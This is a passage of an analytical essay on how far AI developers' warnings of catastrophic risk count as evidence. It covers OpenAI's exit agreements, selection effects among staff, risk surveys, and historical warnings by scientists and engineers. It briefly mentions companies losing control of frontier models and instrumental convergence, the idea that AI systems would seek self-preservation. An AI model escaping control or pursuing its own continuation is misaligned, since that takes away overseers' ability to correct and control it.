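A company can also keep its employees' alarm from reaching the public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company. According to the passage Willison quotes from her report, even acknowledging the agreement would violate it, and anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo had refused to sign this agreement.

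Altman called the provision embarrassing and wrote that he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents leaked to Vox a few days later suggested he and other senior executives had signed papers with such terms. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat could keep people quiet. One participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo had noticed that people who are unsure what an agreement lets them say tend to share almost nothing about the company.

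Agreements that stop departing employees from criticizing an AI company make their silence nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that, without an agreement, 60% of people leaving would criticize the company in public if the danger is high, and 20% would if it is low. The chances of silence are then 40% and 80%, so a departing employee who says nothing should halve a listener's odds of high danger. Now suppose an agreement silences nine out of ten would-be critics. Only 6% speak if the danger is high and 2% if it is low, so the chances of silence are 94% and 98%, and a listener learns almost nothing from it. Public criticism from a departing employee still triples the odds. In practice it could raise them further, because the people most willing to risk their savings to speak are probably those with the strongest reasons.

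Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public without fear of reprisal. Legal protection would make it less risky to speak out, so each warning would be slightly weaker evidence that the speaker was sincere. But the public would hear many more warnings, and could start to take some comfort when former employees raised no concerns.

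### Who joins, who leaves and who gets quoted

Even if nobody lies, exaggerates or stays quiet for money, the developers people hear from may be an unrepresentative sample. People who already fear AI have a reason to join a safety team, while equally skilled people who think the fear is silly may prefer other work. This makes the companies' staff look more worried than the wider field. But some of the most worried people refuse to work on frontier AI, and others join and then resign, which makes the remaining staff look calmer.

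Journalists add another filter by choosing which experts to feature. Zeteo used the headline "9 AI experts warning it could kill us all very soon", and a list with that heading excludes experts who think the risk is tiny. Employees who aren't alarmed also have less reason to post anything.

A made-up example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose 10,000 people have the skills to work at a frontier company, and 1,000 of them are worried about extinction. Of the worried, 30% take such a job, hoping to make AI safer, compared with 10% of the rest. A third of the worried recruits later resign, while everyone else stays. Of the worried employees who remain, 10% speak to the press, compared with 1% of their colleagues.

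| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the skills | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| People the companies hire | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Staff after the resignations | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Staff who speak to the press | 20 | 9 | 69% |

If a fifth of the 100 people who resigned also give interviews, 40 of the 49 people heard in the press are worried, or 82%. A newspaper reader would think that most developers were alarmed, and even a careful survey of new recruits would find two and a half times as much worry as in the field as a whole. The worry of the original 1,000 may be evidence of danger, but it is no better informed for their having joined AI companies, because nobody in the example changed their mind or learned anything from working on AI.

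Small changes in who joins can reverse the result. If only one in twenty of the worried took a job at a frontier company, because the rest refused to work there, the companies would hire 50 worried people and 900 others. Their staff would be about 5% worried, half the share in the field, and their apparent calm might falsely reassure the public. Nobody has measured these rates for real AI companies, so the share of worried developers can't by itself show whether seeing the systems up close makes people more afraid.

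A developer's alarm is better evidence if it began after they started the work, because it can't then be the reason they took the job. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he became alarmed. He could still be mistaken, but he didn't enter the field because of this fear, as someone might join a safety team because they were already afraid.

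## Do builders worry more than informed outsiders?

If developers are alarmed because they feel responsible, they should give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than equally informed people who have never built a frontier system. Their worry should also begin, or at least grow, after they start building. The ideal test would be to ask the same question of a random sample of frontier developers and of equally informed outsiders. Existing surveys had other purposes, and most included few frontier developers, but they show that many people who have never built such a system are also worried.

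### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks people who have published at leading AI conferences what they expect from the technology. Alexander reports that the 2024 survey, published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

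The estimates may have risen since 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the simplest version of that survey's extinction question received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. But the survey used three versions of the question, and one of them already had a median of 10%, so some of the apparent increase may come from wording.

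Alexander concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one. The survey shows that outsiders worry, but not how much developers do, so it supports only half of this conclusion. The closest comparison is from the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of at least 5% among respondents in both industry and academia. People outside the companies are evidently worried too, but the two medians could still be far apart, and "industry" includes many people who have never worked on a frontier system.

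"AI researcher" is a broad category too. Someone can qualify with a paper on medical imaging and have no special knowledge of superintelligence. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Most of them are therefore outsiders who aren't informed enough for this test.

The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the subject. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result wasn't due to committed worriers being more likely to respond, which seems right. It also suggests that people can arrive at 5% without much thought, perhaps to say that something is unlikely but they can't rule it out.

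The way a survey asks for a probability can matter more than who answers. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than usual. This group had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that other studies would find such a large effect, but even a much smaller one could be larger than the difference between builders and outsiders who answered separate surveys.

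AI researchers' biggest worry is usually something other than existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what worried them most. The survey ran in the summer of 2024, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

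A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Those priorities would be strange for someone who fully believed the 10%, so many researchers probably don't fully believe such figures. Hubinger works on the problem every day and presumably takes his own figure more seriously. Builders and outsiders could therefore, like Ruth and Omar, give the same probability but feel very different amounts of dread.

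Policy views are even harder to convert into risk estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could still favor that, just as they could sign the July letter.

### Industry, academia and safety research

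Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared three kinds of expert directly. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear most closely on catastrophic risk:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
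|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics on three of these four statements, the opposite of what we would expect if building AI made people more fearful. But the differences are too small to mean much. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths and every average for industry is a whole number of fourteenths, so there were probably about 7 safety researchers and 14 industry respondents. With groups that small, the gap of 0.3 on whether the risks are overstated could easily be chance.

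The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a fellowship in Cambridge, so it is unlikely that many of them were worried because they felt guilty about having built a frontier system. Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Learning about these ideas might make people worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them.

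Frontier developers seemed more worried than academics in interviews from August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The researchers discussed AI that automates AI research, and gave no probabilities of extinction. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics.

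The debunking argument predicts that pattern, but the interviewees explained it without mentioning guilt. One former frontier researcher said people inside the companies had watched successive arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others said company leaders encourage discussion of the subject, and that "deep believers" in the technology tend to leave academia for the companies. More skeptical interviewees thought companies had an incentive to exaggerate their systems' abilities because they depend on investors.

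Academics face pressure too. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics avoided the topic for fear of losing funding. If they are right, part of the gap exists because outsiders say less than they believe. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and most of the 182 people they invited declined, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations of the gap than for measuring it.

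### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

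| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that every human dies within a decade is far above the panel's median even in the rapid scenario. Coxon's warning about the end of this decade is also hard to reconcile with a median of 1%. So the developers who attracted attention in September appear more worried than a broad group of informed people.

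But those builders chose to speak, while the median comes from a whole panel. Yann LeCun also builds AI, and comparing his estimate with the panel's would suggest that builders are unusually calm. A fair comparison would use the median estimate among frontier developers, but *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does not give separate figures for industry and academic members.

When the same panel began in 2025, it had 76 members from industry, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In the panel's first three rounds, the institute found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert, when chance alone would produce about 20. Those questions were about AI's progress and its effects on things like work and medicine, so industry members might still differ from academics on catastrophe, even though the two groups broadly agree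 about how fast AI will advance.

Officials and analysts who work on national security are another group of informed outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them in 2026. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached their limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. One person's limit might be 1% and another's 20%, so the 61% can't be compared with Hubinger's figure. Still, more than half of a group who mostly don't build AI considered the danger unacceptably high by their own standards, and the survey took place before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

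### Safety specialists inside and outside the companies

Safety specialists give some of the highest estimates of catastrophic risk, and they work both inside and outside AI companies. Comparing the specialists inside with those outside should control for much of the difference in knowledge and outlook between safety researchers and ordinary engineers.

In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in that field and in AI safety. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

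The summit drew people who already took these dangers seriously. A critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and one organizer accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The results also aren't broken down by employer, so they can't show whether attendees who build frontier systems were more worried than the rest.

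A small survey from May 2021 compared answers by employer. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence and doesn't build frontier systems, contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 70% among respondents at MIRI and 26% among those at OpenAI.

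Here the builders were much less worried than the non-builders, but MIRI is an extreme choice of outsider, since most of its staff joined because they think AI is very dangerous. The median was also 26% among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, including those at OpenAI. The groups were tiny, because only 27 people named an employer.

Comparing OpenAI with MIRI suggests that builders worry less than outsiders, but a different choice of outsiders reverses the result. Another survey from around the same time went to safety and governance researchers at a wide range of organizations, but not to OpenAI or DeepMind. Its 75 respondents gave a median probability of 10% to an existential catastrophe due to AI. That is well below the 26% at OpenAI, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have pushed the answers up. The 2026 summit survey is the most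 recent survey of the same community, but it can't settle the matter because it has no breakdown by employer.

### Forecasters and the public

Superforecasters have predicted accurately on other subjects and do not build AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, compared with about 3% for AI experts. Individuals disagreed far more than the two groups did. Even without the most extreme answers at each end, estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

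This gap is weak evidence about how responsibility affects worry, because many of the AI experts had not built frontier systems either. They may have been more worried because they knew more about AI, or because people who expect a technology to transform the world are more likely to study it. Both groups thought AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters thought it even less likely than the experts did, but it happened. That is slight evidence that the experts were better at judging the speed of progress, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can control the result.

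By 2026 superforecasters were no longer consistently less worried than experts. The institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The published medians for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity cover only experts, so it isn't clear whether the old gap has closed there too.

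The public is gloomier than practitioners about AI in general. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew survey, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. If guilt about building AI gave people a dark view of the whole technology, practitioners should be gloomier than the public. But a developer could expect great benefits and still see a serious chance of catastrophe, as Amodei does.

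In a 2026 poll, 27% of US voters thought extinction by AI likely. This is a share of people rather than a probability, and those voters presumably put the probability of extinction far above Hubinger's 10%. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. People who attend such an event have usually taken an interest in the danger already, so the audience doesn't represent outsiders in general. But these results show that people can arrive at very high estimates without having built AI.

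Putting the main estimates side by side shows how much the outcome and the group both vary:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 10% or more |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
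| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40% to 60% |

None of these groups is a sample of frontier developers. Builders could be much more worried than outsiders, much less worried, or anywhere in between, depending on which row is used to represent outsiders.

### Worry that came before the work

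Building AI can't have caused a fear that a developer had before starting. Alexander's best evidence of such an earlier fear concerns Dario Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei debated superintelligence strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a discussion with a 62-page record. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join.

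Alexander says that other company leaders also voiced the fear before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The prediction that worry begins with building is false for these two leaders.

It is harder to tell whether their worry grew afterwards. Amodei now gives a 25% chance that things go very badly, but there is no figure from 2013 to compare it with. Even if his estimate has risen, the reason may be that AI has become much more capable, which would also raise the estimate of an outsider who thought capable AI was dangerous. To detect an effect of building AI, researchers would need to track the estimates of people who joined AI companies and of similar people who didn't, and see whose rose faster.

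Some people may also feel responsible before they build anything. Someone who believed in 2013 that superintelligence could kill everyone, and saw hardly anybody trying to prevent it, might well have felt responsible for preventing it. The early dates are therefore stronger evidence against bias from guilt over one's own creations than against bias from a general sense of mission. But Yudkowsky can have a sense of mission without building frontier systems, so if that is what distorts people's estimates, the problem isn't specific to builders.

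Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became alarmed only after decades of work on neural networks, fit the prediction better. But both say they changed their minds because AI progressed faster than they had expected, so their higher estimates of the risk may have come before any sense of responsibility.

### Would developers be alarmed anyway?

The third step of the debunking argument is that developers would be about as alarmed even if the danger were small. No survey can test this directly, because a survey can only measure alarm at the actual level of danger, whatever that is.

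People who have no frontier system to feel responsible for also report considerable alarm in surveys. More than half of a mostly academic group put the risk at 10% or higher. If responsibility were the main cause of such estimates, they should be rare outside the companies. Critics can still argue that responsibility raises developers' estimates somewhat, but they can't assume that the estimates would fall sharply without it.

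Even a perfect survey that found no gap would not show that responsibility has no effect. The difference between the two groups combines at least three influences, which in terms of odds multiply together:

builders' odds ÷ outsiders' odds = responsibility × inside information × selection

If builders and informed outsiders both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the ratio of their odds is 1. Responsibility might still double builders' odds if inside information and selection together halved them. Companies might, for example, recruit engineers who already worried less about the risk. Reassuring inside information is a less likely explanation, because a company with strong evidence of safety would have good reason to publish it.

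A gap between builders and outsiders wouldn't prove the critics right either. If builders put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and outsiders put it at 10%, the builders' odds would be 2.25 times as high. Guilt could explain the difference, but so could having seen an unreleased model do something alarming.

Developers and academics might also share a source of error, such as essays both have read. The third step would then be true for a reason unrelated to responsibility, and the error would affect alarmed outsiders as much as developers. But academics were not simply echoing today's developers, because the median researcher in the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, five years before Anthropic existed.

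The third step could still be true of particular people. Group averages can't show whether Hubinger would say 10% if he had spent his career in a university. And so few developers speak out that an unusual sense of responsibility could explain why some of them do.

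## Scientists and engineers who feared or regretted their work

Older technologies offer a partial test of whether AI developers would be alarmed even if the danger were small, which surveys can't show. Physicists warned about atomic bombs and nuclear fallout, a botanist about a herbicide, biologists about gene splicing, and engineers about the space shuttle. Most of them had contributed to what they feared. Decades have passed since then, long enough to compare most of their warnings with what happened.

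Regret after a disaster is much less useful as evidence than fear beforehand. A scientist who expresses regret is talking about harm the audience already knows about. The regret may be fitting, like the agent-regret Bernard Williams describes in a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, but the scientist is not making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

### The arms race

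In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic explosion, seven scientists working on the bomb at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent a warning to the US Secretary of War. Their warning, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), predicted that without effective international control, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed its new weapon. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

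*The Franck Report* gave reasons that other people could examine. The basic physics was common knowledge, Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and a country covering a fifth of the world's land was unlikely to be short of uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of the physicist. The forecast was very nearly right, since the test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. It was also a little lucky, because the committee had not allowed for Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who gave the Soviets details of the weapon designs.

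Franck and his colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy. But their forecast depended largely on how hard the bomb would be to copy, and they knew more about that than almost any politician.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had an unusually strong reason to feel responsible. He had written the August 1939 letter, sent in Albert Einstein's name, that urged President Roosevelt to develop the bomb (*The Cosmos in Your Pocket*, 2007). Guilt may have motivated his 1945 warning, but dismissing it for that reason would have meant ignoring a good forecast.

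The same scientists had been wrong about Germany, which never came close to building a bomb. They wrote that they had pressed for the bomb mainly because they were certain German scientists were working on one, and that they lived in "constant apprehension" of it until the last day of the war in Europe. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), many of the project's scientists were Jewish refugees from Nazi persecution, so they had good reason to fear Hitler, but they knew little about the work in German laboratories. They were much better at predicting how quickly others could repeat work they had done themselves.

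### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air and burn up the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the idea to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe soon concluded that it could not happen.

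Such a fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei in the air released energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints their summary. They found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the most dangerous possibility. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

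Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to stop the tests if the chance of this catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower, according to an interview he later gave the novelist Pearl Buck. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that nothing in the 1946 analysis could yield such a figure. The physicists had compared two rates of energy flow and had not estimated a probability. The case for the test's safety rested on that comparison, and Compton's number only made it seem more precise.

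### Sakharov and fallout

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet nuclear weapons program in 1948 and contributed key ideas to its hydrogen bombs. Ten years later, Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated that the tests already carried out would seriously harm or kill about 500,000 people. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which enters living tissue and decays over thousands of years. Each megaton would give a person a dose of only 0.00075 roentgens, but Sakharov expected a future population of 30 billion to receive it. He put the risk of serious harm at 3 in 10,000 per roentgen:

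30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003 = 6,750 victims per megaton

Sakharov rounded slightly differently and got 6,600. He then added radioactive strontium and cesium, which brought the total to about 10,000 per megaton, and multiplied that by the 50 megatons he believed countries had tested by then.

The physicist Frank von Hippel checked Sakharov's estimate against later research in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). Countries had tested 440 megatons in the atmosphere by 1980, which implies about 3 million victims of carbon-14 by Sakharov's method. Using modern figures, von Hippel got between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov had assumed a future population three times as large as United Nations scientists do, but also a lower risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly canceled out.

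The two estimates agree, but both come from models that assume even a tiny dose carries a risk in proportion to its size. Nobody will ever be able to identify the victims among the far larger number of people who get cancer for other reasons, and people will receive about 90% of the carbon-14 dose after 2050.

Guilt over having built the bombs does not seem to have distorted Sakharov's estimate much, since an outsider reached a similar one. A few months after Sakharov's paper, the American chemist Linus Pauling, who opposed nuclear testing but had not designed nuclear weapons, estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, or about 1,800 per megaton. Sakharov's figure was 2,200 per megaton for hereditary disease alone. The categories don't match exactly, and the two men could have shared a bias because both disliked the tests.

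Teller was the calm one among the bomb builders in this dispute, though he had once worried about burning the atmosphere. He persuaded President Eisenhower to oppose a test ban by promising that more testing would lead to almost "clean" bombs, with little fallout. Sakharov's calculation showed that such bombs would still make carbon-14. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected Sakharov's advice, and the largest tests followed in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, after worldwide protests, the Cuban Missile Crisis and further lobbying by Sakharov.

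### Agent Orange

The botanist Arthur Galston had a much more distant connection to the weapon he opposed. In his doctoral research in 1943, he found that a small amount of a compound called TIBA made soybeans flower sooner, while a large amount made them drop their leaves. According to Chou's *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, two military scientists later told Galston that his thesis had led them to investigate the active ingredients of Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces used in Vietnam to destroy forest cover and crops. *The History, Use, Disposition and Environmental Fate of Agent Orange* (Stellman and Stellman, 2010) reports that they sprayed about 20 million gallons of herbicides of all kinds there.

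In 1966, four years after the spraying began, Galston drafted a resolution that went to President Johnson as a petition from plant scientists. The scientists warned of immediate and long-term danger to the environment, animals and people. They argued that destroying crops would inevitably hurt civilians and objected to spraying huge quantities of chemicals whose effects nobody had tested.

They did not identify what turned out to be the worst health danger. In 1966 or 1967 (Chou gives both dates), a private laboratory found that one ingredient of Agent Orange contained dioxin, an accidental contaminant that caused birth defects in rodents. Galston and the biologist Matthew Meselson took the evidence to President Nixon's science adviser, and the spraying ended by 1971. Later studies linked Agent Orange to illness in veterans and their children.

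Jacob and Walters (2005), in *Risk and Responsibility in Chemical Research*, trace how responsibility for Agent Orange passed from the inventor to the manufacturer and then to the military. Galston still felt some of it at 85, when he told students, "I feel this responsibility", as Lambeck reported. But plant scientists with no such connection to the herbicide supported his warning, and the toxicologists did not need to share his feelings to find the dioxin.

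### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg had already given up one such experiment, involving a tumor virus. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he was shocked when other scientists asked for materials for similar experiments. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

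Researchers were using *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Berg and his colleagues warned in their letter that altered DNA might therefore escape and spread, possibly increasing the incidence of cancer. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Both had helped to organize Asilomar, yet they accepted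 that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right.

The 1974 letter called for time to investigate and did not predict an epidemic, so it would be unfair to call it simply mistaken. As evidence weakened the reasons for alarm, the alarm faded and regulators relaxed the rules. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

### The engineers and managers of *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster sections. One of them warned in an August 1985 memo, reprinted by the Online Ethics Center, that the problem had recently become acute. Boisjoly's *Ethical Decisions* describes how the engineers tried to stop the launch the night before. The company at first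 advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers then overruled the engineers.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that a joint in the right booster failed because its seals were destroyed. The people who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it, and the commission thought they would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

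This is the clearest case of a correct warning, but the engineers could not prove it beforehand. Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that the temperature data were "not totally conclusive", but that things were going in the wrong direction and the launch was far outside the engineers' experience. Five shuttles flew safely between the August memo and the disaster, so for months the warnings could have looked like false alarms.

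The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

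NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles. The probability of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the risk was not the same on every flight, but no plausible adjustment for this would make the managers' figure credible.

Feynman explained how officials had misled themselves. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all. Feynman said that if a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge would have no safety factor. He added that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

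It would be too simple to conclude that engineers worry and managers don't. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

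The engineers who built the engines were far less worried than the independent engineer. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure in 135 flights. If the independent engineer's estimates were right, the chance of that record was only 7% to 26%, so he may have been too pessimistic. The chance was 64% under the Marshall engineers' estimate and 99% under Rocketdyne's, so we can't tell from the flights which of those two groups was closer.

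### Calm and wrong

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped car engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley needed time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, after several workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery had died, he told reporters that the additive was safe. To prove it, he washed his hands in the liquid and breathed the vapor for about a minute.

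His demonstration could show only that the additive did not kill quickly. Two outsiders, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson and the industrial disease specialist Alice Hamilton, correctly warned that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public. Leaded gasoline harmed children's brains and adults' hearts around the world, and the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

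Midgley's employer stood to make a lot of money from the additive, so his calm fits the pattern among industry toxicologists. But he was apparently sincere enough to risk his own health. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI, describes him as one of several inventors who harmed themselves through recklessness or delusion. Another was the rocket pioneer Max Valier, who died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. The list omits inventors who were right to be confident, but it shows that a builder's willingness to share a danger doesn't prove the danger is small.

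Midgley also developed the refrigerant Freon, which damages the ozone layer. Nobody understood that until the 1970s, so it was reasonable for him not to worry about Freon when he introduced it. But he should have worried about lead, because other people had already explained the danger.

### Regret after the event

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific director, said in a 1947 lecture that physicists had "known sin". On a visit to Japan in 1960, he said he felt bad about the bomb but did not regret his part in its technical success. He made both remarks after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb did to a city. They are useful to a biographer, but they could not help anyone judge how likely another nuclear attack was.

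The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, reportedly remarked that people sometimes confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Some critics similarly suspect AI developers of boasting when they say they are afraid. Von Neumann's remark may have been unfair to Oppenheimer, whose credit was hardly in doubt, but it suggests another reason not to measure a danger by someone's guilt. People can exaggerate their guilt to seem important or hide it to seem tough, however large or small the danger is.

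Oppenheimer also gave advice about the future. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided to go ahead the following January. People could test the committee's reasons against events without knowing how Oppenheimer felt about Hiroshima.

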